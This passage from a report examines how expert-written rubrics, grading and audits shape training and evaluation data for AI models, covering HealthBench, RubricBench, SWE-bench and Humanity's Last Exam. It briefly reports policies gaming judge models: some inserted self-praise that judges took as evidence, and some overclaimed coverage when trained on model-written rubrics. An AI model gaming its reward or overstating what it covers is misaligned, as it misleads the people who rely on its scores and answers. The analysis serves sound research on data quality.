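Developers don't always use weights. Mehta and colleagues describe a formula with separate terms for required criteria, bonuses and penalties, but in their main experiment every criterion was required and counted equally. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), from Scale AI, which also sells training data, compared adding up the verdicts on each criterion with having a judge model give one overall score based on the whole rubric. The overall score worked consistently better. This suggests that what a rubric contains may matter more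 than exactly how the verdicts are combined, although an overall score makes it harder to trace a bad reward to a particular criterion.

A scoring formula cannot correct for a judge model that the policy has learned to exploit. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies began to include praise for their own answers, such as a statement that the advice below was the most relevant. Judge models often treated this praise as evidence that the advice was relevant.

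### What HealthBench shows about physicians and graders

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, is the best-known collection of rubrics written by professionals. OpenAI built it to test models, but other developers have since trained models with similar rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a comparable Chinese-language test, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Models had generated most of the conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades an answer by checking it against each criterion.

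*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces a typical question, in which an emergency physician asks for the latest guidance on in-hospital cardiac arrests and mentions the depth of chest compressions, the timing of drugs and airway management. The rubric for this question has 10 criteria.

To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians mark whether model answers met a set of 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 marks, which 186 physicians gave across 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, an answer and a criterion, and usually two physicians marked it.

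OpenAI reported that physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often. GPT-4.1's macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, was 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas counted slightly more agreement among the physicians, who were unanimous in 77.5% of cases.

Even that figure is less impressive than it looks, because 77% of all marks were "met". Two physicians who ignored the answers and randomly ticked "met" 77% of the time would agree in about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). GPT-4.1 may apply these criteria about as well as another physician, but that is a modest standard.

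Differences in how strictly individual physicians marked accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 82% depended on the particular case or was unexplained. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Prompt writers could therefore prevent a small part of the disagreement by including the missing facts. Developers have to decide how to combine the conflicting marks that remain.

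A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still miss a dangerous mistake that none of them covers. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by inserting one medical error into each of many model answers without changing anything else. They scored the original and altered versions with the rubrics from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. On all three benchmarks, the most common result was the same score for both versions.

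The original won 59.9% of comparisons on HealthBench, counting a tie as half a win, while random scores would give 50%. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that the original did little better than chance on HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. Farrow and colleagues point out that HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per question, compared with about 11 in HealthBench.

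The inserted errors were mostly serious. Twelve clinical reviewers assessed a sample of 117 pairs, with two reviewers per pair, and in 80% of reviews judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed most readily about wrong doses and thresholds, such as a mistaken blood-pressure target. The rubrics were particularly bad at catching these errors, because a rubric's author can't list every wrong number a model might give.

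Criteria that name specific facts help. When researchers removed them from one set of rubrics, the original's win rate on the hardest errors fell from 79% to 66%, and ties rose from 4% to 39%.

Checking each claim against search results also helped. Among 380 pairs with tied scores, it caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those claims may have been wrong, but a developer who penalized flagged answers would probably penalize many correct ones too.

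### Human and model-written rubrics

Physicians' time is expensive, so developers would like models to write the rubrics. RubricBench measures how well models do this, using 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already recorded a preference. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs from existing datasets. In many, the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. For each prompt, two people independently wrote a rubric, usually with four to six criteria, and a senior reviewer merged the two.

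The researchers then had judge models choose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had written, and with the human rubric. The table shows the percentage of the time that some of these judges agreed with the human preference.

| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
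| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Most judges did about 27 percentage points better with the human rubric than with their own. Generating more model-written rubrics for each prompt did not narrow the gap. With just two human criteria per task, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, compared with 58% with a full rubric of its own.

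The model-written rubrics tended to focus on the wrong things. In one case, a user wanted Java code that would convert any query in the database language SQL into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and "handle all the cases". No short program can do this, so the human rubric required the answer to say so and define which queries it would support. The model's rubric instead required a particular library the user had not mentioned. With the model's rubric, the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything over the honest one.

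Another user wrote only "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric favoured a reply that asked for the interest rate, but the model's rubric checked the calculation and so favoured a reply that assumed a rate of 3%. If used as training rewards, the model's rubrics in both examples would teach a model to hide what it doesn't know.

Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which appearances mislead, which is why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. It may also have narrowed since the test, which covered models released up to early 2026.

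Human rubrics did not make the judges reliable either. The best judge still got about 15% of verdicts wrong. In one example, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

### Training on expert rubrics

The ComplexConstraints experiment tested whether better rubrics lead to better models. Its prompts are professional tasks with many interlocking requirements, such as drawing up a kitchen rota in which nobody with a religious dietary restriction prepares pork. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 900 of these prompts, each with a rubric of 10–40 criteria. The reward for each answer was the fraction of criteria that GPT-5 mini judged it to meet.

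On prompts held out from training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A model of the same family, about 60 times larger but without this training, scored 73.9%. The small model also improved on two tests by other organisations, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. Some of the largest gains came in long conversations, where the model became better at following instructions given at the beginning, even though every training prompt was a single message.

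CoreCraft applies the same idea to agents that work in a simulated company. After one pass through the training tasks, GLM 4.6, a much larger open model, completed 36.8% of held-out tasks, up from 25.4%. It also scored higher on three unrelated tests, including one of retail customer service (68.7% to 76.1%) and one of long tasks with many software tools (18.8% to 25.6%).

Part of the benefit comes from partial credit. If a model meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time, independently, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time. A reward given only for complete success would score an answer that misses one criterion the same as an answer that misses all of them. Surge AI reports that, in another of its agent environments, scoring each criterion separately raised the share of tasks that gave any training signal from 16.8% to 82.7%.

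These results come from a company with an interest in them, and the ComplexConstraints figures come from a single training run. The more important weakness is that neither experiment included a second model trained on the same prompts with model-written rubrics. The results therefore show that rubric training works and that its gains can carry over to other tests, but they don't show that experts had to write the rubrics.

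Mercor's evidence has the same limitation. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes training GLM 4.6 on 874 expert tasks in law, banking and consulting. The share of tasks the model completed at the first attempt nearly doubled from 3.8% on APEX-Agents, a test that Mercor also created, but the trained model still failed more than 90% of the time.

### Rubrics that change during training

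Rezaei and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, compared different kinds of rubric on the same prompts. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on expert problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. The table shows the model's scores on held-out problems, judged with human rubrics, and its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with fixed answers.

| Source of the reward | Held-out expert problems | GPQA Diamond |
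|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| One overall grade from a judge model | 36.7 | 34.5 |
| Model-written rubrics | 37.1 | 36.6 |
| Human rubrics | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Human rubrics with criteria added during training | 41.5 | 38.1 |

Across all their tests, human rubrics beat model-written ones on seven of nine measures, but usually by only a few points, far less than the gap on RubricBench. A judge's accuracy on deliberately difficult pairs therefore seems a poor guide to how much a policy will gain from better rubrics. The comparison on held-out problems is also probably biased towards the human rubrics, because people wrote the rubrics used for the test.

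The best results came from adding to the human rubrics as training went on. For each prompt, the method takes eight answers from the current policy and eight from an earlier version, and pairs them up. A language model looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria. These criteria, about eight per prompt, then count towards the reward.

Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the need for updated rubrics with a question about how to detect carbon dioxide. The original rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds an irrelevant remark about solubility, and another adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Both get full marks. Rezaei and colleagues regard the second addition as a merit that an updated rubric could reward. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the new criterion would reward a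 mistake. A chemist reviewing the additions would probably catch this, but the method doesn't include that step.

The results are good evidence that fixed rubrics become incomplete as the model changes during training. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a talk at a 2026 conference, adds that updated rubrics reduce reward hacking among high-scoring answers, where undetected errors are especially harmful. Neither source shows that developers can do without experts, because the updates extend rubrics that people had already written.

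### Automatic rubrics

Other methods reduce the experts' role much further. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes the rubric, usually guided by a reference answer. On 1,000 HealthBench questions, a policy trained this way scored 0.319, compared with 0.249 for one trained on a judge's single grade. Rubrics also allowed small judge models to grade nearly as accurately as much larger ones.

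The reference answers made the rubrics more accurate and the trained models better. Scale AI presents this as proof that human expertise is crucial, but also says a stronger language model could write the reference. The finding supports giving the rubric writer a good answer to work from, whether a person or a model wrote it.

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from comparisons instead. The researchers show a language model a preferred and a rejected answer and have it write a rubric of criteria that explain the preference. Some criteria are hard rules, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs, and others are broader principles, such as staying focused. The model then judges the same pair using its rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the model picks the rejected answer.

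An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on this data averaged 70.1 across a range of benchmarks, 8.4 points higher than the best existing reward model of similar size. The benefit was smaller when the new reward model was used to train a policy, whose HealthBench score rose from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.5 and 22.7 using two other reward models.

This method can reproduce a preference without showing that it was right. If raters tend to choose replies that agree with the patient, a rubric that rewards agreement will pass the filter. Reward models had chosen the preferred answers to the medical questions, so no doctor had judged them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may inherit biases from the underlying models and data.

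*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) improves automatic rubrics by testing competing versions on artificial pairs of answers. It too relies on a language model to compare the answers, and that model may misjudge work it cannot verify, such as complex code. Developers would most want an expert for this kind of work.

Having experts revise rubrics drafted by a model may be a reasonable compromise. *ClinAlign* (2026) compares models trained on automatically drafted rubrics with models trained on versions that physicians had revised. The revisions raised one HealthBench score from 46.9 to 51.0 and another from 21.2 to 22.9. On a different medical test, they improved two measures and worsened a third.

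Training with rubrics that a model wrote from general health principles produced HealthBench scores of 51.1 and 24.4, about the same as training with the physicians' revised rubrics. Adding more medical questions raised these scores to 52.9 and 27.2. On this evidence, a developer with a fixed budget might gain more by adding questions than by having physicians revise every rubric.

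## How is expert work checked, and how often is it wrong?

Data firms and developers check experts' work before hiring them, during the work, and after delivery. Each check is good at finding some kinds of errors but rarely catches others.

### Tests before and during the work

Most projects start with a qualification test, as PRM800K did. This keeps out people who lack the knowledge or misunderstand the instructions, but a short test is not very precise. On a 30-question test with a 75% pass mark, an applicant who gets 70% of such questions right on average would pass about 28% of the time, and one who gets 80% right would fail about 24% of the time. The test also cannot show how carefully someone will work a month later, or whether they will hand the work to a chatbot.

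Hidden tasks, which are unmarked items with known answers, continue the testing during the job. They can reveal fatigue, falling effort, or tasks that are too hard for everyone.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists check claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist had published in the field and had proposed the research questions. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. The researchers made most of these by adding a mistake to a sentence from the reports, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualifier. The specialists knew about the tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8% of the tests correctly.

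Checking one such claim properly can take hours, so the specialists probably lacked time more than knowledge. In later rounds, models proposed verdicts with supporting evidence, and the specialists decided whether that evidence was better than the existing explanation. After four rounds, their accuracy was 90.9%. Some of that gain must come from the models, which improved from round to round, but the improvement suggests that experts are much better at judging a case than at building one.

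Hidden tasks require somebody to know the answer already, so they favour narrow questions and artificial mistakes. A rater could spot every case where cause and effect had been swapped and still misjudge a real dispute in the literature.

### Two experts and a referee

When a question has no known answer, a project can have two experts answer it independently. If their answers differ, at least one of them has made a mistake or the question is unclear. Projects usually report the percentage of questions on which the two experts agree, but this figure can be misleading.

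Suppose that two physicians grade the same 100 rubric criteria. Both say "met" on 70 and both say "unmet" on 10. They split the other 20 evenly, so that each physician says "met" on 10 of them. They agree 80% of the time, which sounds respectable. But each said "met" on 80 criteria, and random marking at that rate would already produce 68% agreement (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far the raters got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

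κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the physicians had instead both said "met" on 40 criteria and "unmet" on 40, and again split the other 20 evenly, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. So the same 80% agreement can reflect quite different amounts of shared judgement. The HealthBench physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of cases, when chance would give about 65%. If every case had two marks, their kappa would be roughly 0.36.

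Kappa still doesn't measure whether the raters are right. If two raters answering yes-or-no questions are each wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 18% of the questions and are both wrong on 1%. If half of each rater's mistakes instead come from the same outdated textbook, so that they make those mistakes together, they disagree on only about 9% of the questions but are both wrong on about 5%. Agreement rises from 82% to about 91%, while the errors that can't be detected by comparing their answers increase about fivefold. Huang and colleagues criticise using agreement as a stand-in for correctness because it misses blind spots that the experts share.

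When two experts disagree, a senior expert usually decides. This process, called adjudication, makes efficient use of expensive experts. In *LongBanana* (2026), a test of models that compose an image from many reference pictures, 9.2% of the double-labelled judgements went to adjudication. But a senior expert who sees only the disputed judgements will miss mistakes on which both raters agreed. In narrow specialties, it may also be impractical to find a second qualified person, let alone a third to adjudicate.

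### Repeated attempts by several models

Models can provide many more opinions for much less money. A developer has several models attempt each task, often many times, and sends the task to a human reviewer if they keep reaching an answer that differs from the key. This works well for errors such as a dropped minus sign or the wrong letter on a multiple-choice question. It works less well near the limit of what models can do, because models also keep disagreeing with a correct key when a task is too hard for them.

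*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) shows how common these false alarms can be. The researchers flagged 1,140 cybersecurity questions on which models tended to agree on an answer that differed from the key. Another model then checked 998 of them against authoritative sources such as security advisories. The key was correct for 653 questions (65.4%) and wrong for 238 (23.8%). For another 16, both the key and the models were wrong, and 91 remained unresolved. Deleting every flagged question would have removed mostly sound questions that models find difficult, which are often the most useful for training.

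Using models to find faulty test items also fails when their answers match the answer key. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, describes an audit of 15 test sets that examined every item that at least one strong model got wrong. Its developers acknowledge that this method cannot detect faults in items where every model's answer matched the key. An expert and a model might have learned the same misconception, for example, or the model might have memorised a wrong published answer.

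### Random audits

None of these checks gives the error rate of the finished data. For that, the buyer has to draw a random sample after delivery and have trusted experts examine it closely.

Suppose that an audit of 200 random items finds 20 wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but another sample of 200 would give a slightly different number. If the true rate is p, the standard error of the estimate, meaning its typical distance from p, is

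√(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the sample size. The usual 95% interval includes every p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 10%. At a true rate of 6.6% the standard error is about 1.75 percentage points, which puts 10% just inside the limit. At 14.9% it is about 2.5 points, and 10% is again just inside. The audit therefore puts the error rate at roughly 7% to 15%. A supplier who had promised no more than 8% could fairly reply that the result doesn't prove otherwise. With 800 items and 80 errors, the interval would narrow to about 8–12%.

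An audit that finds no errors can only put an upper limit on the error rate. That limit is the rate p at which a sample of n items would contain no errors only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. *VeRA* (2026), which uses programs to generate new versions of competition mathematics problems, reports that 209 generated problems all passed an expert audit, which gives an upper limit of 1.4%. But some of the problems were variants of the same original and shared the program that computes the answer, so a bug in that program would probably have affected all of them. Counting each of the 149 families of variants only once raises the limit to 2.0%. Errors in human work can be related in the same way. If ten experts each wrote 20 of the 200 audited items, and most of the errors came from one expert, the audit provides less information about the error rate than 200 independent items would.

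Auditing a sample also gives an estimate of the total errors but corrects only some of them. Reviewers for *LongBanana* examined a random sample of 5,604 labels and corrected 3.34% of them. If the sample was representative, the full set of 46,700 labels contained about 1,560 errors. The team used the errors it found to identify related labels to check, but changed only about 600 labels in all (1.3%), which would leave about 2% of the labels wrong.

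### When the audited items are the ones models fail

Many published error rates come from samples chosen because models did badly on them, and can be several times higher than the rate for the whole set. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the difference on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images that people have since relabelled twice. According to one of the relabellings, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, but among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% are.

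The relation is simple. If π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of all wrongly labelled items that end up in the sample, and f is the share of all items that do, then the share of wrong labels in the sample is

θ = π × c / f

In Guo's case f was 3.8%, so c was about 21% (11.1% × 21 / 3.8 = 61%). Only about 1.7% of the correctly labelled images were in the sample, because most of them were easy enough for at least one classifier.

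OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is probably the best-known recent audit. SWE-bench is a collection of programming tasks taken from the history of open-source projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies tests it can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

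For the new audit, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details of the implementation that a correct fix didn't need. One test, for instance, imports a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The other seven had various problems.

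The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full set of 500, and that is a minimum, because nobody audited the other 362. o3 usually passed those, so few of them can have tests that reject most correct solutions, but some could have tests that are too lenient. A model can also pass an unfair task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. The tests for one of them required a parameter name that the description never mentioned, and the model recalled it from a project's release notes.

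All 82 faulty tasks had passed three independent reviewers. This isn't very surprising, because a reviewer who reads a task next to its official solution may find the tests reasonable and can't easily imagine every other correct solution the tests would reject. Dozens of failed attempts by a model supply those other solutions, and engineers can then judge whether the tests were right to fail them. Reviewing tasks and examining failed attempts seem to work much better together than either does alone.

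OpenAI followed this order in its next audit, which The Stack dates to 8 July 2026 in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The audit covered SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set from Scale AI that OpenAI had been recommending as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then ran the code and inspected failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 broken tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before they saw the automatic analysis, and found 249 broken tasks.

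The filter covered every task, so these figures amount to 27% and 34% of the whole set, not counting any faults the filter missed. The engineers objected much more often that tests were too weak. They considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

### Humanity's Last Exam

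Programmers wrote SWE-bench's tests for their own projects, and someone else later turned them into exam questions. Humanity's Last Exam is closer to the expert work that developers buy, because specialists wrote its 2,500 questions, answers and rationales for the exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that only questions that models had failed went on to expert review, where each received one to three reviews in the first round. By Guo's formula, this selection should raise the share of wrong answer keys among the questions that reach reviewers.

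In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the rationale separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. A question passed only if there was positive evidence that both it and its answer were sound, and 668 passed. For questions that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections that kept the original aim. Internal experts then chose or combined the proposals, using models as an additional check. This produced 1,143 revised questions, and the other 689 remained uncertain.

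The researchers sorted the faults into 19 types: five for questions, four for answers and ten for rationales. A question can be ambiguous, rest on a false fact or invalid theory, lack necessary information, or contain notation that changes its meaning. An answer can be wrong, incomplete, too vague to check or badly formatted. A rationale can, for example, use circular reasoning, contain contradictory steps, omit assumptions or include unnecessary detail. In each of the five fields where the team made repairs, most faulty answers were simply wrong, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. The faults in questions varied more by field. Nearly all the faulty questions in computer science had notation problems, while most of those in physics were ambiguous or contradictory.

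One of the wrong answers concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another checks how much of it to accept. The question asked what share would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original key gave slightly less than 100%, because graphics chips can round the two calculations differently. The revised key gives exactly 100%, as the theory predicts. The original author evidently knew how the hardware behaves but answered a different question from the one asked. Another answer gave the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of the damage that causes a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of a nerve that moves the eye.

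Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but wrong and unverifiable answers together make up no more than about 37% of the exam, because the reviewers considered about half of the answers to the other 1,832 questions valid. Many of the revised questions had a correct answer with a poor rationale or a formatting error. The reviewers reached no verdict on the uncertain questions, which make up 28% of the total. Repairs were limited to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and in engineering and the humanities most questions that didn't pass were too difficult for the reviewers to settle.

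The models' scores allow a closer estimate. The table shows the percentage of text-only questions that each of six models answered correctly. The last two columns cover only items where the team changed the question or the answer.

| Model | All, original | All, after revision | Changed, original | Changed, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
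| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the whole gain comes from the changed ones. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the changed questions, so the changed questions would make up about 26% of the total (9.95 / 38.04). The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other models and 29% for DeepSeek. This means reviewers found and fixed a fault in the question or answer for about a quarter of the text-only questions, though some of those faults were only in the notation.

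The models ranked in the same order on the revised exam, but the gaps between them changed. DeepSeek trailed Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.1 points on the original exam and by 2.4 on the revised one. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because models helped to propose the repairs and could have moved the new answer keys towards the answers that models tend to give. However, models became 2 to 11 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, once a faulty question had been corrected, which is some evidence that the repairs were right. A developer could use unusually low confidence as one more sign that a question needs human review.

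An earlier audit reached a similar figure for part of the exam. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI to compare the chemistry and biology answers with published literature. It found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. "Misleading" is broader than "wrong", so the two audits don't measure quite the same thing. The Decoder reports that the errors are likely due to the exam's original review process, in which reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

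These rates are far above those of older and easier test sets. *Jais 3* cites estimates of 6.5% for MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and an average of at least 3.3% across ten standard test sets. Harder test sets seem to have more errors because hard questions are harder to write and check, and because selecting questions that models fail keeps a disproportionate number of the faulty ones.

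### Private training data

Outsiders can't inspect the tasks that developers buy for training, so the error rates of public test sets are at best a rough guide to how often those tasks are wrong. Private data may contain fewer errors, because buyers can refuse to pay for bad work and because programming tasks written for training can have tests designed to accept any correct solution, which SWE-bench's tests were not. But errors in private data may also be more likely to go unnoticed, because only people the buyer pays check it, while thousands of people use a public test set and some of them report its faults.

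Public training datasets offer the closest thing to direct evidence, and it is not reassuring. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, describes an experiment that used a model's answers that had been marked wrong as examples of wrong answers. Of these, 16.4% were actually right, but the reference answer was incomplete or the grading program failed to recognise an equivalent one. In a sample of tasks that ask a model to turn questions into database queries, 62% had annotation errors.

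The effect of selecting for difficulty carries over in a modified form. Developers want tasks that the current model solves only some of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier delivers 1,000 tasks, of which 50 have a wrong answer key. The developer drops the tasks that the model solves too easily, leaving 190 sound tasks and 45 faulty ones, which raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 19%. The developer then drops the tasks that the model never solves, removing another 40 sound tasks and 35 faulty ones. Of the 160 that remain, 10 have a wrong key, or about 6%. The second filter reverses most of the increase, but the remaining wrong keys are ones that the model sometimes reproduces.

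Developers can also check data in a way that outside auditors can't, by training on it and measuring the result. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese business press report on the boom in AI data companies, says that some model developers have begun to calculate the return on their data purchases and to run ablations, in which they train with and without a dataset and compare the results. Some have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be bad. An ablation can expose a batch that is bad overall, but a few dozen wrong answer keys among thousands of good tasks would probably make too little difference to notice. The result also depends on the test used to compare the two models. A developer who relied on SWE-bench Verified could have rejected good programming data because the resulting model didn't guess the name of a function.

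## What happens when experts hand the work to an AI model or are paid to hurry?

Quality checks mostly rely on the assumption that the person who submits work also did it. Data firms forbid their contractors to use AI models, but the models are easy to access, and tight deadlines give contractors a reason to use them.

AI developers pay experts for information that their models lack. If an expert pastes in a model's answer, the developer may be paying $90 an hour for its own model's output. By contrast, a client who hires a lawyer to draft a contract may not mind if the lawyer used a chatbot, as long as the contract is sound.

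The risk is greatest on the tasks developers most want, those the current model solves only some of the time. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, an answer key copied from one attempt has an 80% chance of being wrong. Testing the task on the same model may not expose the error. If half of the model's attempts end in the same wrong answer, and the expert copied that answer, the model will appear to solve the task half the time, and the task will look sound and usefully difficult.

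Text written by a model can be good training data. Developers often deliberately train on model-written reasoning chains, which usually work better than chains written by people. But a developer who wants such chains can generate them cheaply, choose which model writes them, and keep track of where they came from. When experts use a model without disclosing it, the developer loses that control. Undisclosed use would also undermine a project such as Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1, whose developers chose not to imitate other companies' models.

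### How common is it?

The available estimates of AI use cover general crowd workers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they had used a model for open-ended questions. The 2023 estimate came from a text summarisation task, which chatbots could already do well, so it may not carry over to harder work.

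Their own survey, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026, collected answers from 155 researchers, mostly in language processing. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen responses they believed a model had written, as had 60% of those with more than five years' experience. These figures count researchers who noticed the problem at least once, so they don't show what share of workers or answers was affected. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

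The table shows what made the 44 researchers suspicious. They could name more than one sign.

| Sign | Share of the 44 researchers |
|---|---|
| Writing style typical of AI | 63.6% |
| Unusually fast completion | 63.6% |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 43.2% |
| Very similar answers from several workers | 31.8% |
| Leftover formatting symbols | 31.8% |
| Close resemblance to known model output | 29.5% |
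| The worker volunteered the information | 20.5% |
| Detection software | 11.4% |

Most of these signs are weak. Formatting symbols are fairly clear evidence, but anyone can delete them, and a careful prompt can make a model write much more like a person. Fast completion indicates low effort but doesn't show whether a model was involved. Detection software does much worse when someone has paraphrased the text or when the subject differs from its training data, and worse still on text that a person and a model wrote together. Style is an even poorer guide in expert work, because a good rubric or worked solution is supposed to be fluent and orderly, and a choice between two answers contains no writing to examine.

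Precautions did not prevent the problem either. Of the 44 researchers, 31 had taken some, most often by warning workers against using AI or including questions that test attention. About a third of the 31 had disabled copying and pasting, which workers can get around by retyping. After finding suspect answers, 25 of the 44 removed them, but six kept them in the data without special treatment.

Nobody seems to have a good measurement of how often highly paid experts hand their work to an AI model. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), which quotes a press report on Mercor, says only that the company has caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. Experts have more to lose than crowd workers if a firm dismisses them, and some probably take pride in the work. But their tasks take hours instead of minutes, so a chatbot saves them far more time. We can't assume that the crowd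 workers' 30–40% applies to experts, or that the experts' rate is low.

### How suggestions change people's labels

A person who reads every item and makes the final decision can still reproduce a model's judgement. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 410 crowd workers, more than 7,000 annotations and hypotheses registered in advance.

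The workers read excerpts from recorded community discussions, such as conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccination, and marked the themes in each one. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without help. The others saw themes suggested by a language model, usually GPT-4. Some saw a plain list, some saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and some saw the themes already highlighted on the form.

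Suggestions did not save time, although the researchers had expected them to. Workers on the New York excerpts spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task.

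They also adopted many of the suggestions, enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. This affects any test that uses the labels as the right answers. Suppose a model agrees with unaided workers on 70 of 100 excerpts. If most workers then adopt its suggestions on 10 of the other 30, its measured accuracy rises to 80%, although the model has not changed. Schroeder and colleagues found a significant increase of this kind when they evaluated models against the assisted labels.

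Routine checks did not detect the change. The researchers had mixed in easy questions to test whether workers understood the task. The overall failure rate was 11.6%, and it did not differ significantly between groups. Measuring how often workers agreed with each other would probably have been misleading too, because people who see the same suggestion are more likely to give the same answer.

The experiment used crowd workers, older models and a task with several defensible answers. A doctor would presumably be harder to sway about drug interactions than a crowd worker about the theme of a conversation. But developers often ask experts for judgements that are also partly subjective, such as which of two legal memos is better. An expert might defer more readily on those questions.

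### Paying for what a model cannot predict

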